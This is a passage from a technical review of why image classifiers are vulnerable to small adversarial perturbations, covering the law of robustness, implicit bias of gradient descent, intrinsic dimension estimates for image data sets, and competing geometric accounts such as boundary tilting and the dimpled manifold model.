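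The same paper also proves that, for any architecture and any randomised algorithm, there are training sets for which a network with the lowest possible loss exists, but the algorithm has a probability arbitrarily close to 1/2 of failing to compute even that network's outputs on the training points. The algorithm can request the data to any finite precision but never receives the exact values. This is again a worst-case result, since the training sets are chosen to make the algorithm fail.

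### The law of robustness

A different line of work asks how many parameters a smooth function needs to fit noisy data. Let the labels lie between −1 and 1, and let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, the average variance of the label for a given input. A model whose mean squared error on the training set is $\sigma^2-\tau$, for some $\tau>0$, has memorised part of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that with high probability every such model with $p$ parameters, fitted to $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, satisfies

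$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithms. Fitting $n$ points exactly generally takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a constant near 1 takes about $nd$.

The main assumption is isoperimetry, a strong form of concentration. For every function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, the value at a random input must stay close to its average:

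$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)} .$$

With $d=3{,}072$ and $c=1$, a function with $L=1$ differs from its average by 1 or more with probability below $10^{-600}$. For $L=20$, the upper bound on this probability is 4%.

If every input has a random label of −1 or 1, a function chosen before seeing the data fits the labels only if it is near 1 on about half of the inputs and near −1 on the rest. By isoperimetry, it takes at least one of these values with a probability of only roughly $e^{-d/L^2}$, so it fits all $n$ points with a probability of at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters of limited size can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law. This rate is essentially the best possible, because placing a smooth bump of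 the right sign on each data point fits well-separated data with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 and $n(d+1)$ parameters.

For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. With all hidden factors set to one, a network with 10 million parameters that memorises noisy labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 3.9. The largest CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt has 512 million parameters, which is enough for a constant of 1.

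Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, and call the comparison highly speculative. They replace the 784 pixels with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts $nd$ between about one and ten million. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. For ImageNet they assume 14 million images and an effective dimension of a few thousand, which gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than any robustly trained network had. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would lower the requirement to 560 million. The suggestion that ImageNet lacks robust models only because networks are too small therefore depends on an effective dimension that is uncertain by a factor of at least fifty.

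### How much vulnerability the law explains

The law assumes inputs with a length of about 1. A CIFAR-10 image with all its values at 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of 27.7, so the common ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on perturbations becomes 0.018 when the image is rescaled to length 1. A step that small can take a score from 1 to 0 only if the slope is at least 55. With the hidden factors set to one, the law requires a slope that steep only for networks with at most 50,000 parameters, one per training image. Ordinary image networks have millions of parameters and are still vulnerable.

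The hidden factors weaken the law further. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512 in the bound. With $c=1$, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant exceeds 1 on CIFAR-10 only for models with fewer than 600 parameters. Peter did not optimise the constants, so the true threshold may be much higher. But as it stands, the theorem supports a claim about scaling, not about any particular network size.

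The law requires label noise, because without it the true labelling might be smooth and a small model could represent it. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the share of examples that good models get wrong as noise, which is a few percent for MNIST. The law also doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise, for instance because training stopped early, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

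The law also assumes a limit on the size of the weights, since three-layer networks with enormous weights can violate it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer networks with ReLU and similar activation functions obey the law without this limit, up to one logarithmic factor. Each neuron in such a network puts a crease in the network's function along a flat surface, and creases on different surfaces cannot cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can change its slope by at most $2L$ at a crease, so a small constant keeps every crease small, however large the weights are.

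### Other data and other measures of stability

Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian data, for points spread evenly over a sphere, and on some positively curved surfaces, where the intrinsic dimension takes the place of $d$. It is unknown whether photographs satisfy it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the assumption and proves a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any data of bounded size. This bound has no factor of $d$, so about 50,000 parameters could in principle suffice for CIFAR-10 instead of 154 million. The original law therefore requires large networks because of how the data concentrate.

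Wu and colleagues also prove a bound of order $n^{1/d}$, for $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, that holds for models of any size. If enough noisy points lie in a bounded space, some neighbours with different labels must be very close together. They conclude that big data can hurt robustness and suggest reducing the training set in some cases. The bound is extremely weak for images. Ignoring constants, it takes $10^{3072}$ samples to reach 10 in 3,072 dimensions, and $10^{15}$ even in 15 dimensions. It therefore doesn't conflict with Prach and Lampert's finding that more CIFAR-10 images increase certified accuracy.

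Von Berg and colleagues restate the law in terms of class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They consider a finite set of classifiers, let $p$ be the logarithm of their number, and assume that even the best of them makes some errors on the full distribution. If $p$ is at least $n$ and $d$ is large, any classifier that fits the training data clearly better than the best one fits the full distribution has a class stability of at most order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. With $p=n$ this bound is $1/\sqrt d$, and a stability of order 1 requires $p$ to be about $nd$. For infinite families, such as neural networks with adjustable weights, they prove a similar limit on the average ratio of score to Lipschitz constant.

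They then trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, between 128 and 2,048 neurons wide, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All the networks they compared had at least 99% training accuracy. Class stability and test accuracy both increased with width and then levelled off, while common measures based on weight size followed a different pattern. On MNIST, class stability also increased with width in networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, for which a score has no useful Lipschitz constant. These results are consistent with the law but do not test its rate, because the law gives only an upper limit on stability and does not predict how far below it a trained network will be. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks also reached only about 50% test accuracy.

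Peter relaxes several other assumptions. If the data come from several groups with different concentration constants $c$, the bound depends on the average $c$ rather than the largest. For example, with ten equally common groups, nine with $c=1$ and one with $c=100$, the average is 10.9 and the bound is three times stronger than if it used the largest $c$. The rate also holds for data with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, and for successive inputs that depend on one another. With $K$ outputs, the bound on the usual Lipschitz constant is weaker by a factor of $\sqrt K$ unless the noise is independent of the input.

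All these results give necessary conditions. Peter cites 2023 work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model stays non-robust however many parameters it has, while another becomes robust once its parameter count $p$ reaches about $nd$. Robustness therefore depends on which function training selects as well as on model size.

### Networks before training

Training starts from random weights, and networks with random weights already have adversarial examples. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved this for networks whose layers become narrower. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one gradient step finds them in two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck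 and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed depth and a wide range of widths.

The reason is easiest to see for a linear score $w\cdot x$ with a random $w$. In high dimensions, $w$ is almost perpendicular to a given $x$, so the score is typically only about $\|w\|\|x\|/\sqrt d$. Moving $x$ by $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ against the gradient brings the score to zero. For a CIFAR-10 image of length 27.7, this distance is 0.5. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the gradient of a random ReLU network hardly changes within a fairly large ball around the input, so the same calculation applies, with constants that grow with depth. If the number of layers grows like a power of $d$, however, a random network can be almost constant, and then it has no adversarial examples.

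These theorems explain more than a large Lipschitz constant does, because they show that an adversarial example lies near any given input and that a simple search finds it. But they apply to random networks, which have not learned to classify anything, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient changed by more than 250% on average along the path of an attack, which suggests that trained networks often do not remain nearly linear.

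### Where gradient descent leads

Once a network labels all its training points correctly, it can reduce the logistic loss further simply by enlarging its weights. The direction of the weight vector still changes while this happens. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved for a class of networks that includes two-layer ReLU networks that the direction approaches a stationary point of the problem

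$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every training point } i .$$

Their result assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Training favours the smallest weights that achieve a given score margin. In a linear classifier, these weights also place the boundary as far as possible from the training points. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that in ReLU networks, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the training points.

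Their simplest example has $d$ training points, each with a single nonzero coordinate equal to $\sqrt d$. Half are labeled 1 and half −1. The network has one neuron per point and outputs $\sum_j y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$. One solution sets $w_j=2x_j/d$ and $b_j=-1$. Each training point then activates only its own neuron and leaves the others well below their thresholds, so no perturbation shorter than $\sqrt d/2$ changes a label.

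The alternative $w_j=x_j/d$ and $b_j=0$ gives the training points the same scores and reduces the sum of all squared weights, including those of the output layer, from $2d+4$ to $d+1$. But at each training point, all neurons except the point's own are exactly at their thresholds. A small step towards all the points with the opposite label therefore activates $d/2$ neurons at once, and a step of length 2.83 in that direction changes the score from 1 to −1. In 3,072 dimensions, the first network tolerates perturbations of up to 27.7.

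The general theorem covers any set of $m$ nearly perpendicular points of length $\sqrt d$, if $m is small enough and both labels are common. Every network that gradient flow can approach, whatever its width, has an adversarial perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ at every training point, although there is a network that is robust to perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. Apart from its sign, the perturbation is the same for all points and all such networks, which could explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. In experiments with random points and labels, networks were still vulnerable when the training set was much larger than the theorem allows, and those with 100 to 8,000 neurons were about equally vulnerable.

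Robustness at training points with random labels is of limited interest, so Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, studied new inputs from $k$ clusters, each with one label. Gradient flow reaches networks that classify new inputs almost perfectly, even with far more parameters than training points. A perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ still changes their predictions, although there is a network that withstands perturbations of size $\sqrt d/8$. If the clusters are tight, simply copying the label of the nearest training point also tolerates perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. Near each input, the robust network responds only to the direction of that input's cluster, whereas the trained network responds to all $k$ directions, much as a linear classifier does. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes this tendency as merging many robust features into one non-robust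 feature.

The result holds at any width, so too few parameters cannot be the cause. However, the setting is very different from photographs. The cluster centres must be nearly perpendicular, while raw images point in broadly similar directions because they have no negative pixel values. The contrast also appears only in very high dimensions. For perpendicular clusters of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the assumptions allow at most nine clusters. The bound on the harmful perturbation, with its constant set to one, is then 18, which is larger than the 6.9 that the theorem guarantees for the robust network.

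The bias also depends on the architecture and the loss. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) proves that replacing ReLU with a polynomial version of it can lead gradient flow to robust solutions on clustered data. But even a favourable bias may take effect too slowly to help. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards the ideal position at zero, but for almost all starting weights the remaining error shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. This result is for ordinary gradient descent, and faster variants are known for linear models.

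Adversarial training changes the objective. For linear classifiers, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that gradient descent on the adversarial loss approaches the direction with the largest robust margin. In the example of Vardi and colleagues, gradient flow converges to a non-robust solution when the network can use either neurons that respond to one training point or neurons that sit at their thresholds for all the others. Linear classifiers don't have this choice, so the proof doesn't establish whether adversarial training leads ReLU networks to the robust solution when both solutions are available.

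## Data manifolds and the directions that training leaves undetermined

Gradient descent can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists. For photographs, one possible reason is that the network's outputs just off the data manifold depend on its random starting weights or on chance features of the training set.

### Curves, surfaces and codimension

A wire bent through a room is a one-dimensional manifold in a three-dimensional space. A bead on the wire can only slide back and forth, although its position in the room is given by three coordinates. Any short enough piece of the wire is almost straight. The direction along that piece is tangent to the wire, and the two directions at right angles to it are normal.

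A $k$-dimensional manifold looks like flat $k$-dimensional space near each of its points. Its intrinsic dimension is $k$, and its ambient dimension $d$ is the number of coordinates of the space that contains it. Its codimension, $d-k$, is the number of independent directions normal to the manifold at each point. The wire has intrinsic dimension 1, ambient dimension 3 and codimension 2.

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes among its test cases a collection of 698 pictures of a face sculpture. Each picture has 64 × 64 pixels, so the ambient dimension is 4,096. The camera position varies in two ways and the lighting in one, so the intrinsic dimension should be 3 and the codimension 4,093. A small turn of the camera changes many pixels in a coordinated pattern, which is a tangent direction. Brightening a single pixel doesn't correspond to any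 movement of the camera or lamp, so that change is almost entirely normal to the manifold.

A low-dimensional manifold need not lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, give the example of the curve $(\sin t, \sin 2t, \dots, \sin 100t)$. It is one-dimensional but spans all 100 dimensions of its space, and a method that looks for flat subspaces estimated its dimension as 98.

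### Estimating the intrinsic dimension of images

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions in which a data set varies most. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that, for CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. These figures describe the best flat approximation to the data. Applying the same analysis to small neighbourhoods gives a local estimate that allows for bending.

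Other methods use distances between images. On an $m$-dimensional manifold, the number of data points within a distance $r$ of an image grows roughly like $r^m$, so doubling $r$ doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. If $T_j(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, this leads to the estimate

$$\hat m(x)=\frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k}\big(\log T_k(x)-\log T_j(x)\big)},$$

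where $k$ is the number of neighbours used. With two neighbours, the second 5% farther away than the first, the estimate is $1/\log 1.05\approx 20$. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, checked the method on artificial dog pictures. They let only 10 of an image generator's 128 inputs vary, and the estimates came out close to 10.

Stanczuk and colleagues estimate dimension using a diffusion model's ability to remove noise. Close to the data surface, the most effective way to clean a noisy image is to move it straight back to the surface, so the model's corrections point in normal directions. The number of independent corrections around an image gives the codimension. For the winding curve, this method gave the correct dimension of 1. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites MNIST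 results from a method of this kind. The table compares them with other estimates, including some for CIFAR-10 from Haldar, Xing and Song's *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024).

| Data | Method | Estimated dimension | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 to 20 nearest neighbours | 13 to 26 | Pope and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 nearest neighbours | 32 | Haldar and colleagues |
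| CIFAR-10 | local principal components | 9 | Haldar and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 3 to 20 nearest neighbours | 26 to 43 | Pope and colleagues |
| MNIST, all digits | 3 to 20 nearest neighbours | 7 to 13 | Pope and colleagues |
| MNIST, digit 1 | eight methods | 8 to 85 | *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 9 | diffusion model | 66 and 152 | *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* |

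The nearest-neighbour figures are probably too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that these estimators fall further below the true dimension as it increases. They also point out that a function with a finite Lipschitz constant cannot raise the dimension of the data, yet estimates made inside image networks usually rise over the early layers. The estimators must therefore be affected by something besides dimension.

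This uncertainty hardly affects the codimension. If CIFAR-10 has dimension 26, its codimension is 3,046, and with dimension 500 it would still be 2,572. Arguments that need only a large number of normal directions therefore don't depend on which estimate is right.

Photographs may not lie on a manifold at all, and Pope and colleagues call the hypothesis controversial. In its favour, random pixels almost never form a meaningful picture, and small changes in brightness or contrast connect each photograph to many similar ones. However, camera noise varies in every pixel, so real photographs also vary slightly in every direction normal to the manifold. In *3L-D* (2026), a data set photographed at six light levels, noise in the darker pictures adds random directions of variation at the small distances that nearest-neighbour estimators use. Different classes may also lie on separate surfaces, and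 Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence for this from several image data sets. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) combines both complications in a model of separate surfaces with different dimensions and a small thickness. Many of the theorems below make the much simpler assumption of a single flat subspace with no thickness.

### Weights that gradient descent never changes

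A linear model shows how normal directions can make a classifier vulnerable. The following calculation is the author's own. Suppose the sign of $w\cdot x$ decides between two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and all images lie in a 20-dimensional flat subspace through the origin of a 3,072-dimensional space. Split the weights into a part $w_t$ within the subspace and a part $w_n$ normal to it. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is

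$$\nabla_w \log\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x}\big) = -\frac{y}{1+e^{\,y\,w\cdot x}}\;x .$$

The gradient with respect to $w$ is a multiple of $x$, so each step of gradient descent adds a combination of training images to $w$. These images have no normal component, so $w_n$ keeps its random initial value throughout training. It has no effect on clean accuracy, because $w_n\cdot x=0$ for every image in the subspace.

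If each weight starts as a random Gaussian number with mean zero and variance 1/3,072, a standard choice, the expected squared length of $w_n$ is 3,052/3,072, so its length is about 0.997. The shortest normal perturbation that cancels a score of 1 is $-w_n/\|w_n\|^2$, with an ℓ2 length of about 1.003. Spread over 3,072 values, this is a root-mean-square change of 0.018 per value, or 4.6 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The perturbation's length is less than 4% of that of a uniformly grey CIFAR-10 image, which is 27.7. Some values change by more than 4.6 steps, but an attacker who changes every value by the same amount, in directions set by the signs of $w_n$, needs only about 5.8 steps, which is within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

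Cancelling the same score can take a much larger step along the data subspace. If $w_t$ has length 0.1, the step has length 10.

Two changes to training reduce the effect. Dividing the initial weights by ten makes $w_n$ ten times shorter, so the perturbation has to be ten times longer. Weight decay, which adds $\tfrac12\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the loss, multiplies $w_n$ by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step of size $\eta$, and the data contribute no gradient to oppose this shrinkage. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, 1.8% of $w_n$ remains after 80,000 steps, so the perturbation would need a length of about 55, twice the length of the grey image.

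Image networks often train with weight decay of about this strength and remain vulnerable, so starting weights that training leaves unchanged cannot be the whole explanation. The argument also applies poorly to the first layer of a convolutional network. A filter covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and small patches of photographs vary in all 27 directions, so gradient descent can change all of these weights.

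### Two-layer networks on flat data

Melamed and colleagues prove a version of the argument for networks with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons, of which they train only the first-layer weights. The data lie in a flat subspace with $\ell$ normal directions. At an image that activates $k$ of the neurons, the normal part of the score's gradient has, with high probability, a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}} .$$

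With half the neurons active, $\ell=3{,}052$ and $d=3{,}072$, this is about 0.5. A large gradient does not guarantee that an adversarial example is nearby, so they also construct one. A single normal direction, reversed for images of the other class, changes the label of any image $x$ in the subspace. The perturbation is no longer than

$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $N(x)$ is the score and $k'$ is the number of active neurons that push it towards the other label.

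The constants are too large for the theorem to be very informative about CIFAR-10. The proof requires $\ell\ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which in this example allows at most eight neurons. If two of the eight are active and favour the other label, the bound on the perturbation's length for a score of 1 is 45, which exceeds the length of the grey image as a vector. The theorem does show that, for a given score, the perturbation's length doesn't need to grow with the size of the image.

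Experiments by Melamed and colleagues support the mechanism more directly. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST images reduced to their 32 main directions, and on points from a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by larger factors moved the boundary farther away in the normal directions and made unrestricted attacks harder, but had almost no effect on attacks confined to the subspace. Because they changed only the starting weights, this is good evidence that those weights caused the vulnerability. However, they had forced the data to lie in a flat subspace. On a curved surface, a direction that is normal at one image may be tangent at another, and training then changes the weights along it. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

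Haldar and colleagues object that the effect disappears if training continues to convergence. The logistic loss keeps enlarging the weights within the subspace while the weights normal to it stay fixed, so the normal share of the weights shrinks towards zero. In the linear example, once the score has grown to 10, cancelling it takes a normal perturbation of length 10. Haldar and colleagues accept that starting weights still matter after finite training, and convergence can be extremely slow. But in their simulations, smaller starting weights and weight decay improved robustness only slightly, so they look for normal weights that training itself produces.

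### Boundary tilting

A linear support vector machine is a classifier whose weights depend only on the training data, not on a random initialization. Tanay and Griffin trained such classifiers to separate handwritten 3s from 7s and found that they put no weight on directions in which the digits never vary, which is consistent with the convergence objection. But the classifiers could put a lot of weight on directions in which the digits vary only a little.

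Tanay and Griffin describe this as tilting the decision boundary. Suppose a boundary separates two classes along one direction with variance 1, and tilts towards another direction with a small variance $v$. For normally distributed data centred on the boundary, changing its angle from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the predicted class of a fraction

$$\frac1\pi\Big[\arctan(\sqrt v\,\tan\theta_2)-\arctan(\sqrt v\,\tan\theta_1)\Big]$$

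of the images. With $v=10^{-6}$, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. Yet the boundary is now about six times closer to a typical image, because the distance shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle. Test accuracy would hardly reveal the difference.

They attribute such tilting to overfitting. In one experiment, they took their images with a noisy left half and a black or white right half and replaced 5% of them with pure noise. With regularisation, which penalises large weights, the classifier's weight vector was 3° from the line between the two class averages. Without it, the classifier fitted every corrupted image, the angle rose to 87°, and barely visible noise could change a label. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation over seven levels raised the angle from 4° to 83°, and the test error was lowest at an intermediate level.

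Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

However, overfitting does not fully explain adversarial vulnerability on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert's ordinary network classified most new images correctly using only low-variance directions, so these directions contain real information about the labels. Regularisation that suppresses them could improve robustness but also remove information that helps accuracy.

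Penalising large weights also works only if the inputs are on a suitable scale. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits to have equal variance in every principal direction and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy. The classifier's error rate was only 1.5%, but perturbations of about $10^{-18}$ could change its answers. Rescaling had amplified numerical residue in directions that should have had no variance, and those directions came to dominate the weights.

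### The dimension gap

Haldar and colleagues study a setting in which normal weights come from differences between clusters of data. Each image belongs to one of $k$ clusters, and each cluster has one of two labels. A distance-preserving map places the $d$-dimensional informative part of the data in a $D$-dimensional space. Each cluster then receives its own random shift, with variance $\tau^2$ per coordinate, and each image receives a little noise. Because the shifts point partly in normal directions, those directions help the network distinguish the clusters, and the weights along them do not vanish at convergence.

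Let $g=D-d$ be the dimension gap, and let $c$ be the share of clusters that have the rarer label. Haldar and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden ReLU layer, trained to convergence, classifies typical new inputs correctly with high probability. It also has a normal adversarial perturbation $z$ with

$$\|z\|_2=O\!\left(\frac{d}{c\sqrt{k\,g\,\tau^2}}\right),\qquad \|z\|_\infty=O\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{\log(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau}\right).$$

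If the total length of the shifts stays the same as $D$ grows, $\tau$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt D$. The ℓ2 bound then levels off, but the ℓ∞ bound falls towards zero roughly like $1/\sqrt g$, so quadrupling the gap about halves it. This happens because the same total change is spread over more pixels, so each pixel changes less. For perturbations within the data subspace, the ℓ2 bound is of order $\sqrt d/(c\sqrt k)$ and does not shrink in this way.

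These are only upper bounds, so the true distance may not fall when the bound does. The assumptions also fit photographs poorly. With hidden constants set to one, they require an intrinsic dimension above 50,000 even for two clusters, while estimates for real images are in the tens or low hundreds.

Haldar and colleagues tested the prediction in more realistic conditions. They added uniform grey borders to MNIST digits, which raises the ambient dimension without changing the distance between any two images. As the borders widened, the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool convolutional networks shrank and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. They also trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches at 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 320 × 320 pixels. Nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension rose only from 21 to 23, but the networks trained on larger pictures were more vulnerable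 to ℓ∞ attacks. The grey borders are the cleaner test because changing the resolution also changes how much of a dog or church each filter covers.

The results qualify Tanay and Griffin's finding that enlarging images of handwritten digits left the change per pixel needed to fool a classifier about the same. Their linear classifiers put no weight on directions in which the data did not vary, so extra pixels that repeated their neighbours gave an attacker little more to exploit. More pixels increase vulnerability when the classifier responds to changes in them that never occur in natural images.

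### Codimension and sampling density

A classifier can be correct everywhere on the data manifold and still misclassify points very close to it. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) define robustness to perturbations of size $\epsilon$ as correctness throughout a tube, the set of all points within $\epsilon$ of the manifold. The tube has as many dimensions as the input space, even if the manifold has few. Adversarial training enforces correct answers only in balls of radius $\epsilon$ around the training images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for a fixed number of images, the share of the tube that these balls cover tends to zero as the codimension (the input dimension minus the manifold's dimension) grows.

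The effect appears even for a straight line with training points spaced $2\epsilon$ apart, so that neighbouring balls just touch. The balls cover 79% of the tube around the line in a plane, 67% in three dimensions and 2.3% in 3,072 dimensions. The share falls because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies close to its outer edge, where a small step parallel to the line leads out of the ball. If the data fill a 20-dimensional flat surface in the same 3,072-dimensional space, and the training points form a grid with the same spacing, the balls cover a fraction of about $10^{-33}$ of the tube.

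How much this matters depends on what the classifier does outside the balls. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare two methods on a pair of parallel $k$-dimensional plates, a distance of 2 apart, with one class on each. One method guarantees correct labels only within distance 1 of each training point. To be right throughout the tube, it needs every point on the plates to lie within $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$ of a training point. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, needs only $2\sqrt{1-\epsilon}$. The first method therefore needs about

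$$\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon}}\right)^{k}\ge 2^{k/2}$$

times as many points. For $k=20$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the factor is about 18,000.

This is a worst case, because it lets the first method give any answer outside the balls. Real networks do better. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench keeps 75% accuracy under attack on images it never saw in training, so its robustness must extend well beyond the balls around its training images. Small coverage means that the training data leave much undetermined, but it doesn't predict how a particular network will behave outside the balls.

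The ideal boundary also depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider two classes on concentric spheres. If the radii are 1 and 2, the best boundary against ℓ2 perturbations lies halfway between the spheres, 0.5 from each. In 3,072 dimensions, the best boundary against ℓ∞ perturbations comes within an ℓ2 distance of 0.03 of the inner sphere. They conclude that we should expect ℓ∞-trained networks to be weak against ℓ2 attacks, and that this weakness need not be a sign of overfitting.

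### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, picture the images as lying on a horizontal sheet. In their model, training first pulls the decision boundary towards the sheet until the two almost coincide. It then presses shallow dimples into the boundary, so that the boundary passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. This takes less bending than an upright boundary, which would have to wind between many small clusters.

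The model would explain why the perturbation looks like noise and does not resemble the other class, since the shortest way across the boundary is straight up or down. It would also explain why all images are about equally close to the boundary, and why adversarial training may reduce accuracy, since it has to make the dimples deeper, which requires sharper bends.

Shamir and colleagues tested the claim about direction on artificial data with 128 intrinsic and 3,072 ambient dimensions. They divided the length of an adversarial step by the length of its part along the data surface. A random step would give a ratio of about 4.9. On two kinds of curved surface the ratios were 33 and 18, so the steps were much closer to perpendicular to the surface than random steps would be. On flat data the ratio was 1.0001, so the step lay almost entirely within the surface.

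For real images, they approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. The table gives the ratios and the share of the score change that the on-surface part of the perturbation produced by itself. The last column, calculated for this report, is one divided by the square of the measured ratio. This would be the expected share if the score were linear and the perturbation followed its gradient.

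| Data | Ratio for a random vector | Ratio for adversarial perturbations | Measured share of score change | Share expected for a linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 8% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 4% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 2% | 3% |

These results are much weaker than those on artificial data. Almost any vector is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations are closer to perpendicular than random ones, while the MNIST and ImageNet perturbations are further from it. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge the low MNIST ratio and suggest it is low because even a linear classifier can separate the digits. The small effect of the on-surface part also adds little support, since it is about what one would expect from that part's length alone.

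In a second test, attacks confined to the surface needed perturbations 3.6 times as long as unrestricted attacks on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet. If the score were linear and its gradient pointed in a random direction, these factors would equal the random ratios in the table. Again, only CIFAR-10 exceeds the baseline, and only slightly. The experiments therefore show that most of a typical perturbation is normal to the approximate surface, but not that networks generally favour normal directions.

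### Disagreements about the shape of the boundary

In the linear example with frozen weights, the boundary is a flat sheet that crosses the data subspace at an angle of about 6°. An image 10 units from the crossing is 1 unit from the boundary, and an image 20 units away is 2 units from it. The geometry is the same in boundary tilting, but the tilt comes from the data. In the dimpled manifold model, the distance to the boundary should be about the same for all images, however far they are from the other class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume no particular boundary shape, since they concern the region that the training data leave undetermined.

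The accounts conflict for flat data. Shamir and colleagues expected no normal component and found almost none, whereas Melamed and colleagues prove that the normal gradient is large. Both results can hold if the gradient is much larger along the surface than normal to it. A ratio of 1.0001 means the gradient along the surface is about 70 times as long as the normal part, so the normal part could be large and still contribute little to the attack.

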